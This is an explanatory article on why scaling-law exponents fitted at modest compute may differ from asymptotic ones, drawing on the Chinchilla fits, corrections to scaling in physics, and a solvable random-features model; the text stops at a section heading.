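# Finite-size effects in neural scaling laws: why exponents measured at modest compute may not be the asymptotic ones

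## What is a scaling exponent, and what does it mean to call it asymptotic?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula for how a neural network's error falls as the network gets larger or trains with more data or computation. In most such formulas, the error falls as a power of the resource, and that power is the scaling exponent. Researchers estimate exponents on networks small enough to train many times, then use them to predict the error of networks that take thousands of times more computation to train. This assumes that the exponent stays the same in between. In physics, a finite-size effect is a departure from a limiting law that occurs because a system is finite and that fades as the system grows. In a neural scaling law, it appears as an exponent that is still changing at the scales where people measure it.

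### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14 percent, on the correct token.

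Three quantities measure the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. C is the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C is about 6ND. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

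### Reading an exponent off a straight line

A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = k·x^(−a), with k and a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log k − a·log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and the exponent is its steepness.

Suppose the error falls from 0.80 to 0.40 when compute rises a hundredfold. In base-10 logarithms, the error has dropped by 0.30 while compute has risen by 2, so the exponent is 0.15. Another hundredfold increase brings the error to 0.20, and another to 0.10. Each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the error falls by the same percentage, so each further cut of the same absolute size takes more compute than the last.

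Kaplan and colleagues found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. These are small, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets researchers study small models in place of large ones.

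A pure power law falls towards zero, and the loss of a language model cannot, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trends had to level off eventually, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the levelling-off into the formula:

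L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because of the text's inherent unpredictability. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Together they make up the excess loss, L − E, and the power laws here apply to this excess, not to the total loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most widely used functional form. It is usually named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results.

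The best published constants for the formula come from a correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published plot, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366.

### Compute-optimal training and its two exponents

A developer with a fixed budget C has to divide it. Since C = 6ND, a model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens, D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

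L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows while the third rises, so the curve has a valley. An IsoFLOP curve is this same plot made from real runs that all use the same compute. At the bottom of the valley the derivative with respect to N is zero, and multiplying that condition through by N gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, state the condition in plain terms: at the optimum, 1 percent more parameters and 1 percent more data help equally. Replacing D by C/(6N) and solving for N yields the best model size,

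N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The power of C in this expression is the parameter-count exponent, ξ = β/(α+β). The best number of tokens grows as C to the power α/(α+β), since the number of parameters times the number of tokens must equal C/6. When α and β are equal, both powers are one half, and model size and data should grow in the same proportion.

The second exponent comes from putting N* back into the loss. The size penalty A/N^α then falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data penalty falls at exactly the same rate, because the optimum condition locks the two penalties into a fixed ratio. Hence

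L* − E ∝ C^(−η), with η = αβ/(α+β)

where L* is the lowest loss reachable at budget C. The curve of L* against C is the compute-optimal frontier, and η is the loss exponent. It is smaller than either α or β, because each unit of compute has to pay for both a larger model and more data.

With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, ξ is 0.513 and η is 0.178, so using ten times the compute reduces the excess loss to 66 percent of its previous value. At 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the training compute of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, the formulas give an optimal model with about 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and 0.16 is excess.

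These are close to the dimensions of Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which favoured training very large models on comparatively little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent near 0.5, and their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same compute.

That work produced the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget; a developer who expects heavy use of a model may deliberately train a smaller one for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

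Laboratories need such formulas because, as Hoffmann and colleagues observed, they can typically train a very large model only once, so they must choose its size and number of training tokens beforehand. To do this, they train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. *Universal scaling law* (2026) describes the conventional method, which models the loss minus its floor as a power of compute, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and fits the coefficients to several small runs. According to Videau and colleagues, frontier laboratories rely almost exclusively on these one-dimensional compute power laws to project the results of their largest runs.

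### Fitted, local and asymptotic exponents

"The exponent" of a scaling law can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A fitted exponent is estimated from a particular set of runs. Its value depends on the range of compute or model sizes those runs cover (the fitting window), the formula, and the optimiser that does the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit had α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, which implies a loss exponent of 0.155, while Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the same experiments implies 0.178. Halving the excess loss takes about 88 times the compute with the first exponent and about 49 times with the second. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy partly to an optimiser that had stopped too early, and their corrected α and β still have standard errors of 0.02 each.

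A local exponent is the slope of the curve at one scale, or over a narrow range around it. For the excess loss on the frontier, it is −d log(L* − E)/d log C. Every smooth, falling curve has a local exponent at every point, but the exponent is the same everywhere only if the curve is an exact power law.

The asymptotic exponent is the value that the local exponent approaches as size and compute grow without limit. No experiment measures it directly. Researchers either derive it from a theory or infer it from a fit by assuming that the local exponent has stopped changing.

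The frontier of the Chinchilla formula shows how much these exponents can differ. The table uses the refitted constants and lists local exponents for the excess loss and for the total loss, which includes the floor.

| Compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Total loss | Local exponent, excess loss | Local exponent, total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.67 | 3.49 | 0.178 | 0.085 |
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | 0.178 | 0.038 |
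| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 0.178 | 0.013 |

For the excess loss, the local and asymptotic exponents are equal at every budget because the two penalties keep a fixed ratio. For the total loss, the local exponent falls by a factor of more than six over the range, and its asymptotic value is zero. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss without a floor, so their exponent of 0.050 is not comparable with 0.178.

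Theory gives the asymptotic exponent a precise definition. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed a simple linear model, power-law random features, whose exponents they could derive mathematically. They write f for compute and d for model size, and define the two exponents by

d* ≍ f^ξ and L* ≍ f^(−η)

The sign ≍ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between two positive constants once the quantities are large enough. The definition doesn't limit how large they may need to be, so an exponent can be correct in this sense without describing any training run that anyone can afford.

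In the theoretical model, d is the number of trainable parameters, the counterpart of N in a language model. Mathematicians often call d the dimension, so it can be confused with the dimension of the data, a separate quantity that Paquette and colleagues call v. A claim that some exponent appears only "at large dimension" is therefore about model size.

### A good fit with a changing slope

A straight line can fit the data closely even if the slope changes outside the fitted window. If an analyst ignores the floor in the table's frontier and fits a line to the total loss between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the line misses the curve by at most 0.01 nats within that window. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in random initialization at about 0.02, so an experiment could easily miss the error. Extended to 10^24 FLOP, the same line gives a loss of 1.70, which no model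 can reach because it is below the floor. The curve gives 1.96.

Subtracting the floor works in this example only because the floor is known and is the only complication in the formula. In practice the floor has to be estimated. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the floor, E, about a fifth of the total excess loss at Chinchilla's budget, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns that a mistaken floor distorts the exponents. The formula may also be incomplete. Videau and colleagues found that model size and data interact in a way that a sum of two separate penalties cannot represent, which causes errors of several percent where the two are most out of balance. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) lists, among other formulas, a "broken" law whose exponents change once the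 model passes a threshold size.

The Chinchilla data already showed signs of a changing slope. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their frontier, the projections from very small models differed from those from larger ones. The loss floor E could account for some bending in the loss, but not for the bend they also saw in the optimal model size N*, because E drops out of the formula for N*. They left the matter to future work.

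The theoretical model allows a cleaner test because its asymptotic exponents are known. Paquette and colleagues used a day of compute on one A100 graphics processor and found that the measured exponents were still changing at the model sizes they reached. They called this a "potential warning" for scaling laws based on experiment alone.

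## Why does a fitted exponent change with scale?

The simplest reason is that an error can be the sum of two power laws with different exponents. On a log-log plot, such a sum is slightly curved, and its slope moves from one exponent to the other. The change is so gradual that data spanning a few orders of magnitude can look straight.

### The slope of a sum

Suppose the excess loss y falls with scale x as

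y = A·x^(−p) + B·x^(−q)

where A and B are positive and p is smaller than q. The scale x can be parameters, tokens or compute. The second term falls faster, so at very large x almost nothing but the first remains, and p is the asymptotic exponent. Differentiating y and multiplying by −x/y gives the local exponent:

local exponent = (p·A·x^(−p) + q·B·x^(−q)) / y

This is the average of p and q, weighted by each term's share of y. If w is the share of the faster term and Δ is the gap q − p, then

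local exponent = p + Δ·w

With p = 0.15, q = 0.35 and a faster term that makes up 30 percent of the excess loss, the local exponent is 0.21.

The same rule explains why the exponent of the total loss falls along the Chinchilla frontier as compute grows. A loss floor is a power law with exponent zero, so the local exponent of the total loss is 0.178 times the excess loss's share of the total. That share shrinks from 48 percent at 10^18 FLOP to 7 percent at 10^24. The excess loss has a constant exponent on this frontier only because its two penalties stay in a fixed ratio, and a third penalty with its own exponent would generally make the excess loss's exponent change with compute.

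### How far past the crossover is far enough?

The two terms are equal at x_c = (B/A)^(1/Δ), the middle of the crossover. Measured from there, the share of the faster term is

w = 1 / (1 + (x/x_c)^Δ)

The local exponent exceeds p by Δ·w. Setting this error equal to a tolerance ε and solving for x gives the distance in decades:

log10(x/x_c) = log10((Δ − ε)/ε) / Δ

For a gap of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.01, the numerator is log10(19), or 1.28, and the distance is 6.4 decades, which is more than the six decades from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP. For a gap of 0.05 and the same tolerance, the numerator drops to log10(4), or 0.60, but dividing by 0.05 gives 12 decades.

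The crossover between the two terms is gradual. If their exponents differ by 0.2, the faster-decaying term's share takes 9.5 decades to fall from 90 to 10 percent, and the local exponent never changes by more than 0.023 per decade.

When the exponents are closer together, the local exponent converges to p more slowly, but its maximum error is also smaller because it can never differ from p by more than Δ. The table shows both effects.

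| Gap Δ | Error at the crossover | Error three decades later | Decades past the crossover until the error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 12.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 9.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 6.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.015 | 3.4 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

Intermediate gaps between the exponents cause the most persistent errors in the fitted exponent. With a gap of 1, the error becomes small within two decades of the crossover, and a gap of 0.02 causes little error to begin with. Three decades past the crossover, the error is largest for a gap of about 0.19. The fitted exponent takes longest to come within a given tolerance of its asymptotic value when the gap is about 4.6 times that tolerance.

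The number of decades also depends on what x measures. If the best model size grows as the square root of compute, 6.4 decades of model size correspond to 12.8 decades of compute. The crossover x_c is also very sensitive to the coefficients. With an exponent gap of 0.2, making B/A ten times larger raises x_c by five decades. Two systems with identical exponents can therefore show different slopes over the same range of scales.

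### Slow convergence where the exponents are known

Physicists who study diffusion measure how particles spread by averaging various powers of the distance travelled. In some systems, each of these averages is a sum of two power laws in time. In *Universal hyper-scaling relations, power-law tails, and data analysis for strong anomalous diffusion*, Vollmer, Giberti and colleagues (2024) calculated how long a simulation must run before the leading term exceeds the other by a chosen factor. This time is the product of that factor and the ratio of the coefficients, all raised to the power 1/Δ. The convergence formula above is the same result with (Δ − ε)/ε as the factor.

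One example from Vollmer and colleagues is a particle that moves along a line at constant speed and may turn back at fixed, randomly spaced obstacles. In the setting with the longest gaps between obstacles, the leading term in some averages would become as large as the other term only at times beyond 10^24, but the simulations reached 10^9. The fitted exponents were systematically too large, even though they described their data as extremely clean. More precise data at the same times would not have corrected this error.

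Fitting the whole distribution of distances at many times together gave better results than fitting one slope per average. In a more favourable setting, this method gave 0.66 ± 0.02 for an exponent whose theoretical value is 2/3.

The error can have either sign. If B is negative, the faster term is subtracted, and the local exponent starts below p and rises towards it. Giberti, Vezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Universality in Anomalous Diffusion*, show that the direction of the bias depends on the signs of the coefficients. In one model they simulated two million trajectories and fitted six growth exponents, all of which were too low. The two worst fits were for averages close to the crossover, at 0.93 and 2.42, compared with theoretical values of 1 and 2.5.

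Giberti and colleagues also describe a more deceptive case, in which long flights are exponentially rare. This system has only one scaling regime in the long run, but at any fixed observation time its exponents form the two-part pattern of a system with two regimes, and they even satisfy the relation that theory requires between them. The apparent boundary between the regimes moves steadily as the observation time grows, which a consistency check at a single observation time would not show.

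A small gap between the two exponents stops being reassuring when the exponents are equal. In that case, Vollmer and colleagues find a power law multiplied by a logarithm. For a loss of the form x^(−p)·ln x, the local exponent differs from p by 1/ln x, so x must reach about 10^43 before the error falls to 0.01.

### Why a curved law looks straight

A researcher would see little of this change in the exponent. In an example with p = 0.15 and q = 0.35 again, eleven training runs are spaced evenly on a log scale over three decades, with the crossover in the middle. The local exponent falls from 0.283 at the small end to 0.217 at the large end, but a straight line fitted to the eleven points has an exponent of 0.250 and is within 4 percent of every point.

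For a language model with an excess loss of 0.49 nats, a 4 percent error in that loss is about 0.02 nats, which is no more than the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs.

R², the usual measure of a line's fit, is the fraction of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. Here it is 0.9986. Random noise of 2 percent in each run lowers it to about 0.997, and it is about the same for eleven runs spread over two decades. R² is this high because it compares the line's errors with the total fall in y, which is more than fivefold over three decades. Any steadily falling curve with a mild bend will give a high R², so a high value is evidence that the loss depends strongly on scale, but little evidence about whether the exponent has settled.

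The standard error of the slope is also a poor guide, because it measures the uncertainty in the slope assuming that the law is a straight line. In the noisy three-decade example it is about 0.004, so a researcher would report an exponent of 0.250 ± 0.004 when the asymptotic exponent is 0.15. Three decades past the last run, the true excess loss is 55 percent higher than the fitted line predicts.

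Statisticians have long warned against this use of straight-line fits. The standard reference is *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007). It concerns how often events of different sizes occur, which is a somewhat different problem from fitting a loss curve. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares 64 published size distributions. It found that fits over one or two decades were unreliable, fits over three to six decades were better, and most of the literature understated the uncertainty of its slopes. The study attributes this to small-number statistics. A slow crossover is a separate problem, and with a gap of 0.2 it can persist for more than six decades.

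The residuals, the differences between the data and the line, are more informative than R². *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking them for trends, because a trend reveals a changing slope or floor before anyone commits a larger budget. In the example, the runs at both ends lie above the line and those in the middle below. With 2 percent noise, the estimated curvature would typically be 3.4 standard errors from zero over three decades, but only 1.5 over two. Over two decades, researchers would need about five times as many runs to detect the bend equally clearly.

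Detecting curvature still doesn't determine the asymptotic exponent. A different sum, with p = 0.22 and q = 0.62 and a crossover more than a decade below the smallest run, stays within 2 percent of the original curve across the three-decade window. The two curves have nearly the same slope and curvature in the middle of the window, but the original's asymptotic exponent is 0.15 and the other's is 0.22. To choose between them, a researcher needs a wider range of scales, much less noise or a theory that supplies one of the exponents.

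### Corrections to scaling in physics

Physicists met this problem decades before anyone trained a language model. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, many quantities follow power laws in the distance from that point. One of them is the correlation length, roughly the distance over which parts of the material vary together. These laws are exact only in the limit, so physicists add terms that fade as the critical point gets closer. Hasenbusch (2010) writes the correlation length as

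f·|t|^(−ν) × (1 + b·|t|^θ + c·t + …)

where t is the relative distance from the critical temperature, ν is the asymptotic exponent and the terms in the bracket after the 1 are the corrections to scaling. Such series have been in use since the 1970s under the name Wegner expansion. With one correction, the formula is the two-term sum in different notation, and θ is the gap Δ.

An exponent fitted without the corrections is an effective exponent. A fitted exponent in a neural scaling law is also an effective exponent if the slope is still changing. Aharony and Ahlers (1980) showed in *Universal ratios among correction-to-scaling amplitudes and effective critical exponents* that theory also constrains the size of the errors. For two quantities measured near the same critical point, theory predicts the ratio of their correction coefficients, to a first approximation. The errors in their effective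 exponents have the same ratio, so the drift in one exponent can be checked against the drift in the other.

Finite-size scaling addresses the fact that simulated systems are finite, while the theory describes infinite ones. Its basic assumption, according to *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011), is that a system departs from infinite-size behaviour once its correlation length becomes comparable with its length. If the system is much longer than the correlation length, its finite size should not matter. The method combines data from several system sizes to infer the infinite-size law. *Localization renormalization and quantum Hall systems* (2023) traces it to work by Fisher and Barber on thin films.

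To extrapolate exponents accurately to infinite size, physicists need to know how fast the corrections fade. In the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, the leading correction is proportional to the system's length raised to the power −ω. *Critical Exponents of the 3-D Ising Model* states that its exponents can be extrapolated only if ω is known, and estimates ω at about 0.70, though earlier steps in the same calculation had suggested 0.85. *A Monte Carlo study of surface critical phenomena* (2011) gives a later estimate of 0.832 ± 0.006. At that value, making the system ten times longer makes the leading correction nearly seven times smaller. The 2011 study adds that a fit can include only a few terms of the series of corrections, and that omitting the rest causes a systematic error.

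### An exponent that moved after twenty years

The integer quantum Hall transition is an example of how a slowly decaying correction can distort even a well-studied exponent. In a strong magnetic field, the Hall conductance of a thin layer of electrons takes fixed values and jumps between them. Near each jump, the distance over which electrons are confined grows as a power law with exponent ν. Simulations had given an often quoted value of 2.34 ± 0.04, which appeared to agree with the experimental value of 2.38 ± 0.06.

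Slevin and Ohtsuki (2009), in *Critical exponent for the quantum Hall transition*, simulated one standard model to a precision of 0.03 percent and included in the fit a correction that shrinks slowly with system size. The correction's exponent was −0.17, so making the system ten times wider reduces the correction by only a third. With the correction included, ν rose to 2.593 (95 percent confidence interval 2.587 to 2.598), which was six of the old standard errors above the old value and no longer agreed with experiment. They concluded that the earlier agreement was a coincidence and that models which ignore the forces between electrons probably cannot explain the transition.

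The new value has not been entirely stable either. When Slevin and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Irrelevant corrections at the quantum Hall transition*, reanalysed their existing data with a different assumption about the form of the correction, they obtained values from 2.53 to 2.57, instead of their earlier 2.59 to 2.61. The statistical errors were at most 0.004, so the choice of formula affected the result far more than the noise did. Dresselhaus, Sbierski and Gruzberg (2021), in *Numerical evidence for marginal scaling at the integer quantum Hall transition*, report evidence that the approach to the limit may be so slow that simulations measure only an effective exponent, which depends on the details of the model.

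Other models of the same transition may converge much faster. *Localization length exponent in two models of quantum Hall plateau transitions* (2018) found a correction exponent of 4.3 in a lattice model. A tenfold increase in size then shrinks the correction by a factor of about 20,000, so small systems are adequate. A slow crossover in one model is therefore weak evidence of a slow crossover in another, even when both describe the same phenomenon.

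### What carries over to neural networks

The algebra carries over completely because it depends only on the loss being a sum of power laws. Two practices also carry over. One is fitting several sizes together with an explicit correction term, and the other is checking whether leaving out the smallest systems changes the fitted exponent.

Physicists also expect systems that differ in detail to share the same asymptotic exponents, a property called universality. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that this holds for neural networks, so that changing the architecture or data alters the coefficients but not the exponents. Even if the hypothesis is right, fitted exponents could differ between models, because the coefficients determine where the crossover occurs. Huckestein found in *Corrections to Scaling in the Integer Quantum Hall Effect* that finite-size corrections could explain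 why exponents had seemed to differ between energy levels.

The theory behind the corrections is much harder to transfer to language models. In the Ising model, physicists know which powers to expect and can estimate them independently. They can also use the correlation length to judge when a system is large enough. Language models have no established equivalent of either, so a researcher who adds a correction term must estimate its exponent from the same noisy data as the other parameters, and that data spans only a few orders of magnitude. Power-law random features, the solvable model that Paquette and colleagues studied, avoids this difficulty because its loss consists of four terms whose exponents can be derived.

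## What exponents does a fully solvable model predict?

Power-law random features is a linear regression problem in which two numbers, one for the data and one for the target, determine the scaling exponents. Paquette and colleagues found that the possible values of these numbers fall into seven regions with different formulas for the exponents. In three of the regions, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues measured for language models. A law with separate penalties for model size and data gives the right exponents in only one region.

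### The data, the target and the model

Each input x is a list of v numbers called features. Feature j is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation j^(−α), so later features vary less. The label is a weighted sum of the features in which feature j has weight j^(−β). A larger α concentrates the data's variation in the first few features, and a larger β makes the label depend more on them.

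These α and β describe the data and the target, and the exponents of the loss follow from them. They are not the loss exponents of the Chinchilla formula.

A fixed random matrix W, with v rows and d columns, mixes the features into d numbers, and the model's prediction is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the d weights, θ, so raising d enlarges the model without changing the data. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) uses a very similar set-up to represent a neural network whose parameters stay close to their random starting values. Such a network is approximately linear in its parameters, and its features are an imperfect version of those of an infinitely wide network.

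The loss is the average squared error. Written out over the features, with b_j = j^(−β) for the true weights, it is

P(θ) = Σ j^(−2α) · ((Wθ)_j − b_j)²

The labels contain no noise, so the loss floor is zero and the whole loss is excess loss.

The model is trained with one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step draws a new example, computes how the squared error on that example would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The learning rate, γ, sets the size of the adjustment. Because each step uses one new example, the number of steps, r, is also the number of training examples, which corresponds to D in a language model. A step takes about d operations, so Paquette and colleagues write compute as f = r·d, dropping the factor of 6 from the usual formula.

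### Signal and noise in the expected loss

The expected loss after r steps obeys a Volterra equation, in which a quantity depends on its own past values:

P(r) = F(r) + K(r−1)·P(0) + K(r−2)·P(1) + … + K(0)·P(r−1)

F(r) is what the loss would be after r steps of gradient descent with the exact average gradient. The other terms come from noise, because each step estimates that gradient from one random example. The estimate is noisier when the loss is higher, so step s adds an error proportional to P(s). Later steps gradually remove this error, and K(r−1−s) is the share left at step r.

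Noise raises the loss, and a higher loss produces more noise. This feedback stays bounded if the values of K add up to less than 1, because each unit of loss then causes less than one further unit over the rest of training. This condition limits the learning rate. For learning rates up to half the limit, Paquette and colleagues prove that P(r) stays within constant factors of F(r) + K(r)/γ, so the feedback does not change the exponents.

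### Four terms of the loss

F splits into three parts and K contributes one. The table gives their sizes for 2α > 1, without constant factors, and evaluates them at α = 0.7 and β = 1.2.

| Term | Cause | Size | At (0.7, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | d weights cannot represent all v features | d^(−2α) if 2β > 1, d^(−(2α+2β−1)) if 2β < 1 | d^(−1.4) |
| Aligned features | Training has not yet reached the smaller features | r^(−(2α+2β−1)/(2α)) | r^(−2) |
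| Distorted features | The random matrix scatters part of the large features over slow directions | d^(−1) · r^(−(1−1/(2α))) if 2β > 1, absent if 2β < 1 | d^(−1) · r^(−0.286) |
| Gradient noise | Each step uses one random example | r^(−(2−1/(2α))) | r^(−1.286) |

The aligned-feature term is the easiest to derive. Each step reduces the squared error along feature j by a fraction of about 2γ·j^(−2α), so learning feature j takes on the order of j^(2α) steps. After r steps, the model has learned roughly the first r^(1/(2α)) features. Bordelon and colleagues then add up the remaining features' contributions to the label. Feature j contributes j^(−2α−2β), and the sum over all features beyond k is proportional to k^(−(2α+2β−1)). Substituting k = r^(1/(2α)) gives the power of r in the table.

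A model with d weights can represent about d features, so the same sum with k = d gives the capacity term when 2β < 1. When 2β > 1, little of the target lies beyond feature d, and the larger error comes from the random mixing, which leaves a small part of even the leading features that the model cannot represent. That error is about d^(−2α), and only a larger model can reduce it.

The mixing also causes distortion, but training can remove it. W spreads a small component of the leading features, of order 1/d, across many directions that SGD learns slowly. The loss falls quickly at first, then slowly for a long time while SGD learns these directions, and finally flattens at the capacity limit after about d^(2α) steps. The distorted-feature term is a cross-term because it depends on both d and r.

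The noise term does not contain β because noise enters along each feature in proportion to how much that feature varies in the data, whatever the target is. When β exceeds α, the noise term falls more slowly than the aligned-feature term, so SGD noise, rather than the difficulty of the target, determines how fast training progresses.

### The exponents for α = 0.7 and β = 1.2

With a fixed budget f, a model of size d can train for r = f/d steps. Substituting this into the last column of the table shows how each term responds to model size:

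- Gradient noise: f^(−1.286) · d^(1.286), which rises with d.
- Aligned features: f^(−2) · d^2, which also rises but is far smaller.
- Distorted features: f^(−0.286) · d^(−0.714), which falls.
- Capacity: d^(−1.4), which falls faster.

Up to a constant factor, the loss equals its largest term. On logarithmic axes each term is a straight line in d, so the largest term traces a chain of straight segments, and its lowest point has to be a corner where a falling segment meets a rising one. The rising segment is gradient noise. It meets the distorted-feature term where

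r^(−1.286) = d^(−1) · r^(−0.286)

Dividing both sides by r^(−0.286) leaves r^(−1) = d^(−1), or r = d. The best number of steps is therefore proportional to the number of parameters. Since f = r·d = d², the best model size is d* = f^(1/2), and ξ = 0.5. Substituting r = f^(1/2) into the loss at that point, r^(−1.286), gives f^(−0.643), so η = 9/14 ≈ 0.643.

The distorted-feature and capacity terms meet at another corner, r = d^1.4, where a model has learned everything it can. There, d = f^0.417 and the loss is f^(−0.583), which is a worse exponent. The next table compares three ways to spend 10^12 operations, with every constant factor set to 1. Its last four columns are powers of ten.

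| d | r | Capacity | Aligned | Distorted | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10^7 | −7.0 | −14.0 | −7.0 | −9.0 |
| 10^6 | 10^6 | −8.4 | −12.0 | −7.7 | −7.7 |
| 10^7 | 10^5 | −9.8 | −10.0 | −8.4 | −6.4 |

The middle row is the optimum. The smaller model trains to its limit and ends with about 5 times the optimum's loss. The larger model stops while noise still dominates and ends with about 19 times the optimum's loss.

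The noise term overtakes the aligned-feature term only after an initial period whose length does not depend on d. So Paquette and colleagues warn that small simulations may balance the aligned-feature term against distortion. If that balance held exactly, the exponents would be ξ = 0.63 and η = 0.74, both too high.

### Four phases and three subphases

Other values of α and β change which terms matter and where they meet. Paquette and colleagues divide the (α, β) plane into four phases. Phase I has three parts and Phase IV has two, so there are seven regions in total.

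| Phase | Conditions | Terms that meet | ξ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | 2α > 1, 2β < 1 | Aligned, capacity | 1/(2α+1) | (2α+2β−1)/(2α+1) |
| Ib | 2α < 1, 2β < 1, 2α+2β > 1 | Aligned, capacity | 1/2 | α+β−1/2 |
| Ic | α < 1/4, 2β > 1 | Aligned, capacity | (2α+2β−1)/(2S) | α(2α+2β−1)/S |
| II | 2α > 1, 2β > 1, β < α | Aligned, distorted | β/(α+β) | 1 − 1/(2α+2β) |
| III | 2α > 1, β > α | Noise, distorted | 1/2 | 1 − 1/(4α) |
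| IVa | 0.293 < α < 1/2, 2β > 1 | Noise, capacity | 1/2 | α |
| IVb | 1/4 < α < 0.293, 2β > 1 | Noise, aligned | (β−α)/T | (1−2α)(2α+2β−1)/(2T) |

In Phase Ic, S = 3α+2β−2αβ−1. In Phase IVb, T = 2β−α−2αβ. The boundary is at 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The loss does not follow a power law if α + β is below 1/2.

With α held at 0.7, η rises from 0.167 at β = 0 to 0.583 at β = 0.5, where Phase Ia ends, and to 0.643 at β = 0.7, where Phase II ends. Raising β further makes the target easier but leaves η at 0.643, because gradient noise is now the limiting factor. The optimal strategy in Phase Ia is to train each model to its capacity limit, whereas in Phases II and III it is to stop when distortion starts to dominate the loss and use the remaining compute for a larger model.

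The feature variances have a finite sum when 2α > 1, even with infinitely many features. If 2α < 1, the sum grows with v, so Paquette and colleagues keep v proportional to d. The learning rate then has to shrink as d^(2α−1) to keep training stable.

The loss exponent η changes continuously across every boundary, but ξ can jump. At β = 0.7, ξ jumps from 0.50 to 0.58 as α drops below 0.293. On this boundary, two corners give the same loss exponent with different model sizes, so they are hard to tell apart from the loss alone.

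### Why one half keeps coming back

The best model size grows as f^(1/2) in Phases Ib, III and IVa. In all three phases, r is proportional to d at the optimum, but for different reasons.

In Phase III, the gradient noise and distortion terms share the factor r^(−(1−1/(2α))). The noise term is also multiplied by 1/r and the distortion term by 1/d, so the two are equal when r = d, for any α and β in this phase.

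In Phases Ib and IVa, the best strategy is to train to the capacity limit. The smallest features that a model of size d can represent have a variance of about d^(−2α), and learning them with learning rate γ takes about d^(2α)/γ steps. In these phases γ is proportional to d^(2α−1), so reaching the limit takes about d steps. In Phase Ia the learning rate doesn't have to shrink as the model grows, so reaching the limit takes about d^(2α) steps. This is more than d, so the best model size grows more slowly than the square root of compute.

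Paquette and colleagues regard the repeated one half as a sign of a possible universal law and as theoretical support for the Chinchilla rule. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* also takes the agreement as a reason to use the model as a test bed. The agreement is suggestive, but a measured ξ of 0.5 is weak evidence about the mechanism, because it is consistent with three phases and η varies widely within them. In Phase IVa, the value of ξ also depends on the learning rate. Paquette and colleagues used the largest stable rate, but a smaller one does better in Phase IV. At α = 0.4 and β = 0.7, tuning the rate moves ξ from 0.5 to 0.517 and η from 0.4 to 0.414.

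### What a two-term law leaves out

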